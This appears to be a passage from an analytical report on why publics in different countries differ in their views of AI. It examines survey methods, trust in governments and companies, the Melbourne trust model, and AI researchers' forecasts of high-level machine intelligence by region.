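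Vu and Lim (2022), in *Effects of country and individual factors on public acceptance of artificial intelligence*, found that economic development, government effectiveness and innovation had no direct effect on whether people in 28 European countries accepted AI and robots. These factors did affect how threatened people felt about their jobs and how confident they were with digital technology, and both of these predicted acceptance. A country's circumstances could plausibly affect acceptance by shaping what its people expect. But a general unease about change could also make people both fear for their jobs and reject robots, which would produce the same results.

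### Multilevel models

With more than two countries, researchers usually turn to multilevel models, in which

answer = overall average + the country's departure from it + the person's departure from the country's average

The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation that comes from differences between countries. Jungherr and colleagues estimated it at 4.8 percent in a study of support for military AI in nine countries. In *Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, Rice and Wu (2025) found that where people lived explained 5 to 7 percent of the variation in general opinions of AI among 32,330 adults in 20 economies.

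Even a small intraclass correlation can mean large differences between countries. On a yes-or-no question where about half of all people say yes, an intraclass correlation of 5 percent means that country percentages have a standard deviation of 11 points. A country one standard deviation above the average would then be 22 points higher than a country one standard deviation below it.

A researcher can then add people's other answers to the model and see how far the differences between countries shrink. When Jungherr and colleagues added perceived benefits and risks of AI, attitudes to military force, trust in major powers and a few other factors, the variance between countries fell by 48 percent. By this measure, about half of the differences between the nine publics arose because they had different proportions of AI optimists, hawks and so on.

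Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, seem to have found the opposite. They used a 2023 online survey in which 30,994 people in 35 countries said whether they would accept an AI companion, mental health advisor, doctor or teacher for their child. After they adjusted for trust in online information, optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety, loneliness and gender, countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points.

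The choice of questions probably explains much of the contrast. Believing that AI is good for society is very close to supporting a particular use of it, so a model that includes this belief is bound to account for much of that support. Loneliness and life satisfaction are much less closely related to such support, and nobody in the 35 countries reported what they expected an AI doctor to do well or badly. All four statements in that survey also favored AI, so a habit of agreeing could have produced part of the 30 points. A large unexplained remainder shows only that the survey didn't measure whatever causes it, which may or may not be culture or values.

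### When countries and individuals point in different directions

Multilevel models are most useful for separating relationships within countries from relationships between them. Within a country, people who expect more from science may like AI more. People may also like AI more in countries where average expectations of science are higher, but either pattern can exist without the other. Researchers therefore split each person's answer about science into the country's average and the person's difference from that average, and estimate a slope for each.

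The relationship between science optimism and views of AI differs within and between countries. Flanders and Nungsari grouped their 24 countries by values, without using the answers about AI. In ten mostly secular and liberal countries, including the United States, Japan and Sweden, a person one standard deviation more optimistic about science than their compatriots was about 14 percentage points more likely to call AI good for humanity. In ten countries with more mixed values, including Nigeria and Peru, the figure was 8 points. The third group, Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, had the lowest science optimism but the highest share of favorable answers about AI, at 66 percent of those with an opinion, compared with 61 percent in the secular group.

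Somebody who saw only the averages of the three groups might conclude that faith in science does little for people's opinion of AI, or even harms it. That would be an error of ecological inference, since it treats a pattern among groups as a fact about individuals. (More people in the third group had never heard of AI, so its 66 percent describes a more selected part of the public.)

The same error can also make people's views look related when they aren't. In one hypothetical country, 80 percent of people expect AI to change their lives and 80 percent approve of it. In another, both figures are 40 percent. Within each country, people who expect change are no more likely to approve than people who don't. Across the two countries, approval still rises one for one with expected change, even though expecting change doesn't affect anyone's opinion.

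Dong and colleagues reduced this danger by testing their model of fear on individuals before using it to predict differences between countries.

### A regression on the Ipsos percentages

The published Ipsos results are percentages for whole countries, so a regression on them has one observation per country. The calculation below is original to this report and uses the 2026 figures for 32 countries. It first measures how closely three answers follow the share of people who say AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

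| Share of people who | Correlation with "more benefits than drawbacks" | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to change their daily life profoundly in 3–5 years | 0.92 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| trust companies that use AI with their personal data | 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| say that AI products make them nervous | −0.15 | −0.47 to 0.21 |

A correlation of 0.92 is extremely high for survey data. Nervousness, by contrast, is almost unrelated to the overall verdict. A regression on the first two answers gives slopes of about 1.02 for expected change and 0.26 for trust. China is about 35 points above the United States on expected change and nearly 40 points above it on trust, so the 47-point gap in the verdict splits as follows:

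47 = 36 (expected change) + 10 (trust) + 1 (left over)

It doesn't follow that the two publics disagree mainly about how much AI will do, somewhat about companies, and hardly at all about values.

The regression cannot represent a difference in values between countries, because it fits one pair of slopes to all 32 and so assumes that people everywhere weigh expected change and trust in the same way. The 1 point left over is only the amount by which these two countries depart from the common line. The assumption of common weights is also doubtful. Flanders and Nungsari trained a model on 23 of their 24 countries and used it to predict who in the remaining country would view AI favorably. The model did little better than guessing when that country was Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia or Morocco.

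The slopes are also too large to describe individuals. If they did, someone who expects change and trusts companies would be 128 percentage points (102 + 26) more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks, compared with someone who does neither. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 100 points. With 32 countries the slopes are imprecise, and the true total could be lower, but it would have to be much lower to resemble an ordinary relationship between two survey answers. So something at the country level is probably raising expected change, trust and approval together.

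Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements, could help explain why the three favorable answers rise together, since all three come from statements that people could agree with. It can't be the whole explanation, because nervousness comes from the same kind of statement and the habit would make it rise with approval too. But if nervous people really do approve of AI less, the habit could be weakening a clearly negative correlation to −0.15. The make-up of the samples could also contribute. Where Ipsos interviews mostly affluent city dwellers, all three favorable answers are likely to be more common than in the country as a whole.

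A correlation of 0.92 also doesn't show the direction of cause. Someone who likes AI may use it more and therefore expect it to change daily life, or the expectation may lead them to like AI.

The question about daily life does not measure a capability forecast either. In the model of net evaluation, a capability forecast can strengthen a verdict but not reverse it, so it should not by itself correlate with approval across so many countries. Expected change does correlate with approval, which suggests that many respondents interpret "change my life" as "improve my life". If so, the question partly measures the approval it is supposed to explain.

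Finally, the split between 36 and 10 points is fragile, and leaving out a few countries could shift it. Expected change and trust each follow the verdict so closely that they must correlate with each other at 0.5 or more, which limits how well the regression can separate them. The 32 countries also provide less evidence than 32 independent cases would, because neighbors such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore share media, trade and history.

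### What an adequate survey would ask

The remedy is to measure each component directly by asking the same people about the same event. Here is a set of questions about office work.

| Component | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability forecast (c) | From 0 to 100, how likely is it that by 2036 AI will be able to do most office work as well as people do? |
| Benefit expectation (b) | Suppose it can. How likely is it that services such as medical advice will become much cheaper for people like you? |
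| Harm expectation (h) | Suppose it can, and that the government and companies do nothing about it. How likely is it that more than one worker in ten will lose their job within five years? |
| Institutional trust | Now think of what the government and companies would really do. How likely is it then? |
| Value weights (w_b, w_h) | Which of these two futures would you prefer? (Both describe the outcomes as certain.) |
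| Net evaluation (V) | Does AI have more benefits than drawbacks, or more drawbacks than benefits? |

Together, the two questions about job losses measure trust without asking about approval of the government. A person who answers 60 to the first and 45 to the second expects institutions to remove a quarter of the risk. A longer survey would have separate questions about the government and companies.

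To estimate the value weights, a pollster could ask people to choose between a future that resembles today and one in which medical advice is nearly free but some workers lose their jobs. The pollster would randomly vary how many workers in every hundred lose their jobs. If half the people in one country accept the second future when the number is six, and half the people in another accept it only when the number is three, the second public puts about twice as much weight on a lost job relative to cheap advice. Forecasts don't affect the choice because the question specifies what happens. It also has to specify what happens to the workers who lose their jobs, since losing a job is worse where there is no unemployment pay. Some people will reject the premise anyway, as respondents to the scenario survey seem to have done when they gave the destruction of humanity a low risk rating. Asking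 afterwards whether people believed the description would help to identify those who rejected it.

The pollster should then repeat the set of questions for a superintelligence, because two publics can agree about office software and still disagree about superintelligence. A random half of the sample should give their overall verdict first, and the other half should give it last. If people adjust their probabilities to fit a verdict they have just given, the two halves will give different probabilities.

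Each country needs a random sample that includes people who are never online. With a typical standard deviation of 30 on the 0 to 100 scale, the margin of error for the difference between two countries' averages is about 2 points with 2,000 people per country and about 12 points with 50. Anchoring vignettes and pairs of contradictory statements would show how people in each country use the scales, and a list experiment in China would show whether people there are hiding their views.

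With these answers, the researcher can calculate V for each person instead of inferring weights from slopes, and check whether it predicts that person's stated verdict. If it predicts well in the United States and badly in China, the Chinese verdict depends on something the survey missed. If it predicts well in both, the researcher can recalculate the American verdicts using the Chinese harm expectations, or the Chinese value weights, and see how much the gap shrinks. Even with better measurement, the result depends on which country is used as the reference, so the researcher should report the results from both directions as a range, such as "between 10 and 18 points are due to harm expectations".

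Interviewing the same people every year would help show whether forecasts influence opinions or the reverse. If people whose forecasts rose in the first year tend to become more favorable in the second, but a change of opinion in the first year doesn't predict a later change in forecasts, then forecasts are more likely to influence opinions. An experiment that changes one belief in a randomly chosen group would provide stronger evidence.

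Data from China and the United States are enough to split the gap between them, but not to explain why people in China hold the beliefs they do. For that, researchers would need data from dozens of countries, or at least a few well-chosen pairs. South Korea and Japan would be a good first pair because both are rich, aging democracies where nearly everyone is online, but South Koreans are far more excited about AI.

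## Trust in governments and companies

Pollsters could measure trust as a forecast by asking how much harm people expect institutions to prevent, but the large polls ask vaguer questions. Ipsos asks people whether they trust their government to regulate AI "responsibly", and Pew asks whether they trust their country to regulate it "effectively". Some respondents will predict what officials will do, and others will say what they think of those officials. Values also affect the answers. A libertarian and a trade unionist may both expect the US government to leave AI companies alone, but the libertarian may call that responsible and the trade unionist may call it negligent.

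### How far people trust their governments

According to Ipsos's 2025 figures, charted by Stanford HAI, 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any of the 30 countries shown. The average is 54 percent. Singapore's share is the highest at 81 percent, followed by Indonesia (76), Malaysia (73) and Thailand (70). The chart has no figure for China. Southeast Asians are also among the most enthusiastic about AI and Americans among the least, so trust looks like a promising explanation for the gap in enthusiasm.

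Other polls make it look less promising. In a poll that same spring, Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 55 percent across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share was 44 percent in the United States, higher than in Japan, Italy, Brazil, Argentina and Greece. For a third measure, the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) asked people in 47 countries whether current laws and safeguards are enough to make AI safe. The table compares the three measures.

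| | Trust government to regulate responsibly (Ipsos) | Trust own country to regulate effectively (Pew) | Current rules are adequate (Melbourne) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 44% | 29% |
| Japan | 32% | 41% | 23% |
| Canada | 40% | 64% | 27% |
| South Korea | 46% | 55% | 37% |
| Brazil | 48% | 36% | 54% |
| Germany | 49% | 70% | 33% |
| Argentina | 61% | 33% | 39% |
| India | 65% | 89% | 73% |
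| Indonesia | 76% | 74% | – |
| Singapore | 81% | – | 52% |
| China | – | – | 69% |

Argentines trust their government more than Germans trust theirs on Ipsos's question, but less than half as much on Pew's. Across the 21 countries that both organizations polled, the two sets of answers correlate at only about 0.3, which is very low for two versions of nearly the same question.

Pew's results may differ from Ipsos's for several reasons. Pew counts people who have "some" trust, which is a low bar. It also asks about trust in the country, and a Canadian who dislikes the prime minister may still trust Canada's courts and civil service. Ipsos's samples are online and Pew's are face-to-face, which could explain why trust in Argentina and Brazil is lower in Pew's data, although trust in India is higher in Pew's data.

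Brauner and colleagues suggested that trust in government might account for the large unexplained part of the gap between German and Chinese ratings of AI scenarios. How well the data fit this suggestion depends on how trust is measured. In the Melbourne figures, Chinese people are twice as likely as Germans to find the rules adequate, but Pew's figures don't suggest that Germans distrust their regulators.

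### Forecasts and approval

People in the same country differ by party in how much they trust the same regulator, which suggests that their trust is not purely a forecast based on the information they have. Poushter and colleagues found that, two months after a Republican president took office, 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people.

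Opinions of foreign regulators follow politics even more closely. In Australia, 53 percent of people on the right trust the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15 percent on the left. In Germany, 43 percent of people who like the right-wing populist party AfD trust the European Union to do so, compared with 78 percent of those who don't. Few of these people can have compared the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, with its American counterparts, so their answers seem to reflect their general opinions of the United States and the EU.

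Overall, a median of 53 percent trust the EU on AI, 37 percent trust the United States and 27 percent trust China. In Nigeria, by contrast, 79 percent trust the United States and the same share trust China, but only 46 percent trust their own country. Nigerians are also among the publics most optimistic about AI, so distrust of one's own government evidently doesn't rule out optimism. If Nigerians expect foreign companies and governments to shape the AI they use, their optimism may depend more on trust in those than on trust in their own government.

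Party doesn't explain all of the American result. If every American were as trusting as Republicans, the United States would only reach about Pew's international median. Many Americans also seem to expect too little regulation. In a 2025 survey cited by Stanford HAI, 41 percent thought federal rules on AI would not go far enough, and 27 percent thought they would go too far. The two parties differed little on this, although they differ by 18 points on trust. This may be because the question about regulation is closer to a forecast, though "far enough" is still a value judgment.

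### How far people trust companies

Trust in companies also matters because they build AI systems and hold people's data. In Ipsos's 2026 poll, 73 percent of people in China trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, compared with 36 percent in South Korea, 34 percent in the United States and 30 percent in Japan. Trust was similar in the last three countries despite their very different attitudes to AI.

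People in most places trust governments somewhat more than businesses on AI. In 2025, Ipsos found average trust of 54 percent for governments and 48 percent for businesses. Americans may be an exception. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) subtracts the share of Americans who distrust an institution to use AI responsibly from the share who trust it. AI companies score −14, better than large technology companies in general (−18), social media (−23) or the federal government. Americans gave positive scores only to themselves, their families and their friends.

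Trust in companies also differs more between rich and poorer countries than trust in governments does. Gillespie and colleagues asked people how much confidence they had in various institutions to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. The table shows the share of people with at least moderate confidence.

| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government | 65% | 58% | 7 |
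| Commercial organizations | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| Big technology companies | 84% | 64% | 20 |

The emerging economies include China, India and Saudi Arabia, where most people are confident in their government, but also Argentina, Colombia, Hungary and Romania, where at least half are not. Trust in the state alone therefore leaves most of the global divide unexplained. People in poorer countries are also much more willing to believe that Google or Huawei will use AI for the public good. Perhaps they have had better experiences with technology companies or have heard less about their misdeeds. They may also like AI more and so think better of the people who make it.

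### The Melbourne model

Gillespie and colleagues went further than most pollsters by trying to work out what trust in AI depends on. They surveyed between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country and asked each person about one of four topics, chosen at random: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose patients, AI that helps managers choose whom to hire, or AI in general.

They then fitted a structural equation model, a larger version of mediation analysis, in which four drivers affect acceptance of AI both directly and through trust. Each coefficient is roughly how many standard deviations the outcome rises when the driver rises by one, with everything else in the model held constant. The path from trust to acceptance is 0.43. A driver's indirect path is its path to trust multiplied by 0.43, and the last column below is the sum of its direct and indirect paths.

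| Driver | What it covers | Path to trust | Direct path to acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Adequate rules, confidence in institutions | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Motivational | Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge | Understanding of AI, skill, training | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Uncertainty | Concern about risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

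On these figures, confidence in rules and institutions matters almost three times as much for trust as expected benefits do, and concern about risks hardly matters. The model accounts for 79 percent of the variation in trust and 72 percent of the variation in acceptance.

Such high percentages are a reason for caution. The institutional driver includes the statement that there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with AI. Someone who feels comfortable with AI will say they are willing to rely on it, so the driver and the outcome partly measure the same thing. A habit of agreeing with statements would also raise the answers about safeguards, benefits and trust together and hide some of the effect of risk.

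People also judge AI rules without knowing them. Although 83 percent of respondents were not aware of any law or policy on AI in their country, 43 percent on average agreed that the rules were adequate, so at least 26 percent must have approved of rules they didn't know about. Even in China, where awareness was highest at 49 percent, at least 20 percent did so. Their answers can hardly be forecasts based on the content of the rules, although people can sensibly trust a government to handle matters they don't follow.

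The two groups of countries differ widely throughout the study. In emerging economies, 57 percent of respondents trust AI systems and 84 percent accept them, compared with 39 and 65 percent in advanced economies. Once the model includes the four drivers, living in an emerging economy adds almost nothing to acceptance (a coefficient of 0.03 at most). The drivers therefore account statistically for nearly all of the difference in acceptance, but so would any measure this close to general approval of AI, as in the regression on Ipsos's percentages.

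The samples probably exaggerate the contrast too. Half of the respondents had been to university, and Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerians were unusually urban and well educated. Among people with high incomes, 69 percent found the rules adequate, compared with 28 percent of people with low incomes.

### South Korea, Japan and other exceptions

Across the 25 countries in Pew's data, the share of people who trust their own country on AI has a correlation of about −0.5 with the share who are mainly concerned about AI. Concern tends to be lower in countries with more trust, but trust accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in concern. Without India, which is extreme on both measures, the correlation is about −0.4.

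Australia and Canada don't fit this pattern well. About two thirds of people in each trust their country to regulate AI, but 49 percent of Australians and 45 percent of Canadians are mainly concerned about AI. They don't seem to think a competent regulator will take care of whatever worries them. Or they may see good regulation as a way to limit the damage from something they would still prefer not to have.

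A comparison of Greece and Germany suggests that trust could explain at most about half of the difference in concern between them. In Greece, 22 percent of people trust their country and 47 percent are mainly concerned, compared with 70 and 29 percent in Germany. Poushter and colleagues also report trust separately for people who are mainly concerned, equally concerned and excited, and mainly excited. These figures imply that about 34 percent of Greeks who trust their country are mainly concerned, compared with 51 percent of other Greeks. If 70 percent of Greeks were trusting, and the trusting and untrusting groups each kept their present level of concern, the national figure would fall from 47 to 39 percent. Lowering German trust to the Greek level in the same way would raise concern in Germany from 29 to 38 percent. Each change is about half of the 18-point gap, but both calculations assume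 that trust itself causes the difference in concern within each country.

By contrast, trust accounts for little of the difference in concern between South Korea and Japan. South Koreans trust their country more than the Japanese do (55 percent against 41) and are less often mainly concerned (16 percent against 28). But by the same calculation, giving Japan South Korea's level of trust would close only about 1 point of the 12-point gap in concern, because concern is higher in Japan both among people who trust their country and among those who don't.

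South Korea is usually counted as an exception because its people are enthusiastic about AI without trusting the companies that use it. Their trust in government is less unusual, at Pew's median but below Ipsos's average. The most favorable figures come from a 2025 survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 54 percent of South Koreans thought governments were likely to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately, compared with an average of 42 percent. So South Koreans may be relying on the state to keep companies in check. They may also expect such large benefits that they accept careless handling of their data, which would be a difference in values or in forecasts of benefits.

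Japan is harder to explain, because trust there is low on every measure. It has the second-lowest figure in Ipsos's chart, and only 23 percent of Japanese people find the rules adequate. Yet 31 percent say AI makes them nervous, far fewer than in India, where trust is high. A reluctance to agree with survey statements could lower both reported trust and reported nervousness. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pew's questions don't ask for agreement, and Pew also found low trust and less concern in Japan than in most countries.

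Perhaps people in Japan expect little harm from AI even if institutions do nothing to prevent it. Trust matters only in proportion to the harm that institutions would have to prevent. If Carla, the imaginary respondent who expects institutions to prevent nothing, put the chance of harm at 0.2 instead of 0.75, her V would be 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.2) = +0.32, even with no more trust in her government. Japan's modest excitement would also fit this explanation if people there expect neither great benefits nor great harms from AI. The published figures on the three trust questions can't confirm it, because none of the questions covers harm without intervention.

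Within Japan and South Korea, people who are mainly excited about AI are more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who are mainly concerned. The shares are 52 and 32 percent in Japan, and 66 and 40 percent in South Korea. Trust can therefore help explain why some Japanese people worry more than others, even if it does not explain why Japan as a whole is so calm.

### Whether trust over AI is just trust in government

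The OECD's survey is the best source on this question because it measured trust in many parts of public life. It asked people how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six things when using AI: better tailored services, lower costs, protection of personal information, human oversight, transparency and fair treatment. On average across the OECD countries, 35 percent of people were confident of none of the six, and 22 percent were confident of five or six.

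People who trust their government were more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust in government were not necessarily more optimistic. Inferring a pattern across countries from a pattern across individuals would be the ecological fallacy in reverse.

The OECD also used a regression to find which beliefs predicted confidence in more of the six outcomes, controlling for country, age, education, knowledge of AI and general trust in the government and civil service. The strongest predictor was the belief that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. People who held this belief were confident in 0.75 more outcomes, on average, than similar people who did not. Confidence in how the government uses personal data was associated with 0.25 more. So opinions about technology policy seem to reflect more than general trust.

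However, people who thought their country would succeed in cutting greenhouse gas emissions were confident of 0.39 more outcomes. Climate policy is very weak evidence of whether an algorithm will treat benefit claimants fairly. The OECD's explanation is that both issues require governments to handle long-term or fast-moving problems. That is reasonable, but a general belief that the government is competent would produce the same result.

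Two other comparisons suggest that some distrust is specific to AI. Across the OECD, 52 percent of people think that public agencies would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, but only 32 percent are confident that agencies using AI would protect that data from misuse. The questions are not identical, so some of the 20-point difference may come from the wording. Older people trust their national government slightly more than young people do, but they are much more sceptical of its use of AI. Among people aged 50 and over, 41 percent are confident of none of the six outcomes, compared with 24 percent of people under 30.

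### Which way the influence runs

People might like AI because they trust the institutions that control it, or trust those institutions because they like AI. Poushter and colleagues provide some evidence for the second possibility. In Brazil, 58 percent of people who are mainly excited about AI trust the United States to regulate it, compared with 30 percent of people who are mainly concerned. It seems unlikely that many Brazilians became excited about AI because they trust American regulators. Excited people generally have more trust in every regulator the survey asked about, including foreign ones, so part of the link between excitement about AI and trust in one's own country's regulators probably comes from a favorable view of AI or a positive outlook in general.

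Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 17 countries in late 2022 and again in late 2024, with new samples each time. Trust in AI systems declined in most of them, and worry increased. In Brazil, the share who felt worried rose from 50 to 75 percent, and the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71 to 44 percent. But the average rating of current regulation across the 17 countries was the same in both years, so a loss of faith in the rules can't have caused the overall decline in trust. People who had become warier of AI also didn't simply rate everything connected with it lower. There were exceptions, such as Germany, where the share who found the rules adequate fell by 10 points.

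A change of government is a better test of whether trust affects concern about AI, because trust can shift abruptly while the technology stays much the same. In the United States, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in January 2025, yet the share of Americans mainly concerned about AI barely moved in Pew's polls between August 2024 and June 2025. Democrats may still have become more worried while Republicans became less so, as should have happened if trust strongly affects concern.

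The largest change in the OECD data was in South Korea, where the share expecting appropriate regulation of new technology rose by 12 points between 2023 and 2025. South Koreans elected a new president in June 2025, which may have contributed. However, the share also rose by at least 5 points in Australia and Switzerland, where the same parties stayed in power.

Asking people directly whether safeguards would increase their trust is less helpful. Gillespie and colleagues listed eight assurances, such as a right to opt out or checks by an independent body, and 83 percent of people said that these would make them more willing to trust an AI system. But this is easy to say, and hardly anyone would claim that safeguards put them off. An experiment could instead describe the same medical AI to everyone and randomly vary whether the national government, the EU or the manufacturer oversees it. If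 Greeks accepted the system more readily under the EU than under their own government, and Germans made no distinction, the difference would match their trust in the two institutions. Their general liking for AI couldn't explain it, because each person would be assigned a regulator at random.

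## Forecasts of AI researchers by region

Public polls rarely ask people to forecast AI capabilities, and the Ipsos question about daily life is only a rough substitute. Since 2016, several surveys have asked AI researchers a more exact question, requesting dates and probabilities for machines outperforming people at everything. Researchers who studied in Asia expect this sooner than those who studied in North America.

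### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, about a fifth of those they contacted. Most respondents estimated when there would be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each gave three estimates, such as the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50 percent.

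For the whole sample, that year was 45 years away. It was 30 years away for the 68 people who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years away for the 64 who took theirs in North America. The two largest national groups differed slightly more, with 28 years for China (36 people) and 76 for the United States (53 people).

The regional gap remained when Grace and colleagues controlled for gender, citations, seniority and question wording in a regression on the logarithm of each person's forecast. With Asia as the baseline, the coefficient for North America was 1.05, so North Americans expected the wait to be about 2.9 times as long as Asians did (e^1.05), with a 95 percent range of roughly 1.9 to 4.3. Europeans expected it to be about 1.7 times as long. Citations, seniority and gender made no clear difference.

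The survey instead asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over particular jobs, and then all jobs. The table gives the number of years from 2016 until respondents expected a 50 percent chance of this.

| | Asia | Europe | North America | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 30 | – | 74 | 2.5 |
| Full automation (every job) | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 1.6 |
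| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |

The Asian and North American dates are less than half a year apart for truck driving but 64 years apart for full automation. This may be because respondents had all seen the same self-driving prototypes, whereas none had seen anything like full automation and they had to rely on their general outlook. Retail sales is evidence against this explanation, because it is about as concrete as truck driving and the dates still differ by a factor of two. Fewer than a hundred people answered the question about full automation, so each regional figure for jobs probably rests on about thirty people or fewer, and any single row is weak evidence.

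The answers about the distant future are also inconsistent. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job. Yet the Asian group expected machines to reach that level at tasks in 30 years and to automate all jobs in 104. They also expected full automation before the automation of AI research, which is impossible, since AI research is a job. Different people answered the questions about tasks and jobs, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves on that point, but the change of wording moved the Asian forecast by 74 years, more than the 44-year gap between the continents. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports the same effect in the whole sample. The median respondent put HLMI 40 years away when asked directly, and 90 years away when asked about several occupations first.

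Researchers also didn't know how much they disagreed. More than half guessed that their own date for HLMI differed "not much" from the typical researcher's.

### What the region of a first degree stands for

Grace and colleagues used where a person earned their first degree as a stand-in for country of origin, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved elsewhere. Someone who went from a university in Beijing to a laboratory in California counts as Asian. So we can't infer from the figure of 28 years what people in Chinese laboratories thought, and still less what the Chinese public thought.

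The label "Asia" is also misleading, because 56 of the 68 people in the group came from China and India. At most 12 came from Japan, South Korea, Southeast Asia and everywhere else, so the survey can't help explain why South Koreans are so much more excited about AI than the Japanese.

All the respondents had published at the same two conferences and could read the same papers, so a lack of technical information probably doesn't explain the regional gap in forecasts. Growing up during rapid economic growth might make fast progress seem normal. Selection is another possibility, because people who move abroad to work on AI may expect more from it than people who study it close to home. Comparing Chinese-educated researchers in China, Chinese-educated researchers in the United States and their American-educated colleagues would help show whether upbringing or workplace matters more. Upbringing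 would look more important if the Chinese-educated researchers in the United States made forecasts similar to those of the researchers in China, and workplace would if their forecasts were closer to those of their American-educated colleagues.

### Whether the gap lasted

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found a difference in the same direction in a 2019 survey with 289 usable forecasts. They report that people with first degrees from Asia gave timelines 49 percent shorter than people with first degrees from North America. However, the coefficient in their table is −0.47 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to timelines about 38 percent shorter. They also warn that none of the significant results in this analysis would remain significant after correcting for testing many variables at once, so the 2019 survey is weak support on its own.

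Much better evidence comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published two years later in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It covered six publication venues instead of two. The forecasts of HLMI came from 624 people with first degrees from Asia, 499 from Europe, 414 from North America and 72 from elsewhere. As in a 2022 survey, the Asian group expected HLMI significantly sooner than the North American group.

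The published gap is now 11 years, but it compares Asia with all other regions combined, so we can't compare it directly with the 2016 gap of 44 years. The whole sample's forecast for HLMI had also moved much closer, to 2047, which was 24 years away. If those 24 years are an average of the two groups' forecasts weighted by group size, the Asian group expected to wait about 17 years and everyone else about 28. By this rough estimate, the others still expected a wait about 1.6 times as long.

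Question wording still mattered more than region. Respondents asked to name the year by which HLMI would have a given probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

### Good and bad outcomes

Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how HLMI would turn out for humanity in the long run, assuming that it would exist at some point. This assumption separates expected benefits and harms from the capability forecast, which few public polls do. Here are the median probabilities in percent, which don't add up to 100 because each is a separate median.

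| Outcome | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| On balance good | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Neutral | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Asian group gave more probability to good outcomes and less to moderately bad ones, but the same probability to the worst. If we score the outcomes from +2 to −2 and weight each score by its median probability, the total is 0.40 for Asia (0.15 × 2 + 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.05 × 2) and 0.20 for North America. Both totals are positive, so neither group should oppose HLMI given these forecasts and scores.

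A score of −2 makes extinction only twice as bad as an outcome that is bad on balance, which few people would accept. At −8, the total is +0.10 on the Asian forecasts and −0.10 on the North American ones, so two people with the same values but different forecasts would reach opposite verdicts. At −20, both totals are clearly negative. The difference in forecasts therefore changes the verdict only for people who give extinction between 6 and 10 times the weight of an outcome that is bad on balance, and nobody asked the researchers for their weights.

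Grace and colleagues asked researchers directly about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 percent in the Asian group and 5 percent in the North American and European groups. We might expect the reverse from public polls, in which Asian respondents are more relaxed about AI.

Shorter timelines can't easily explain the 10 percent. Someone who expects HLMI sooner may give a higher total probability of extinction, but the chance that HLMI arrives and causes extinction can't exceed the chance that it causes extinction once it exists. The Asian median for "extremely bad" outcomes was only 5 percent. The explicit mention of disempowerment may have made respondents think of other scenarios. People also tend to answer with round numbers like 5 and 10, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. The safest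 reading is that researchers from Asia were at least as worried about extinction as the others, while also expecting more good from AI.

The survey's questions about concern are less useful. About half of the respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, respondents may have found a scenario concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the ratings don't separate these reasons. In the earlier model's terms, a concern rating mixes h with w_h. Grace and colleagues don't publish these ratings by region, and a regional difference would be hard to interpret even if they did.

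### Surveys within China

Surveys of people who live in China give less consistent results. Zeng and Sun (2023) collected 1,032 responses in mid-2021 for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, partly by sharing the questionnaire on the messaging service WeChat. Only about 29 percent of respondents worked in AI. In the survey, "strong AI" covered both human-level AI and superintelligence.

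About three quarters of respondents thought strong AI was achievable, and 77 percent thought people should develop it, although 68 percent thought it would pose an existential risk. If everyone answered the last two questions, at least 45 percent thought people should develop strong AI despite the existential risk. Among the 63 respondents with honors from Chinese AI organizations, 79 percent thought people should develop it and 72 percent thought it would pose an existential risk.

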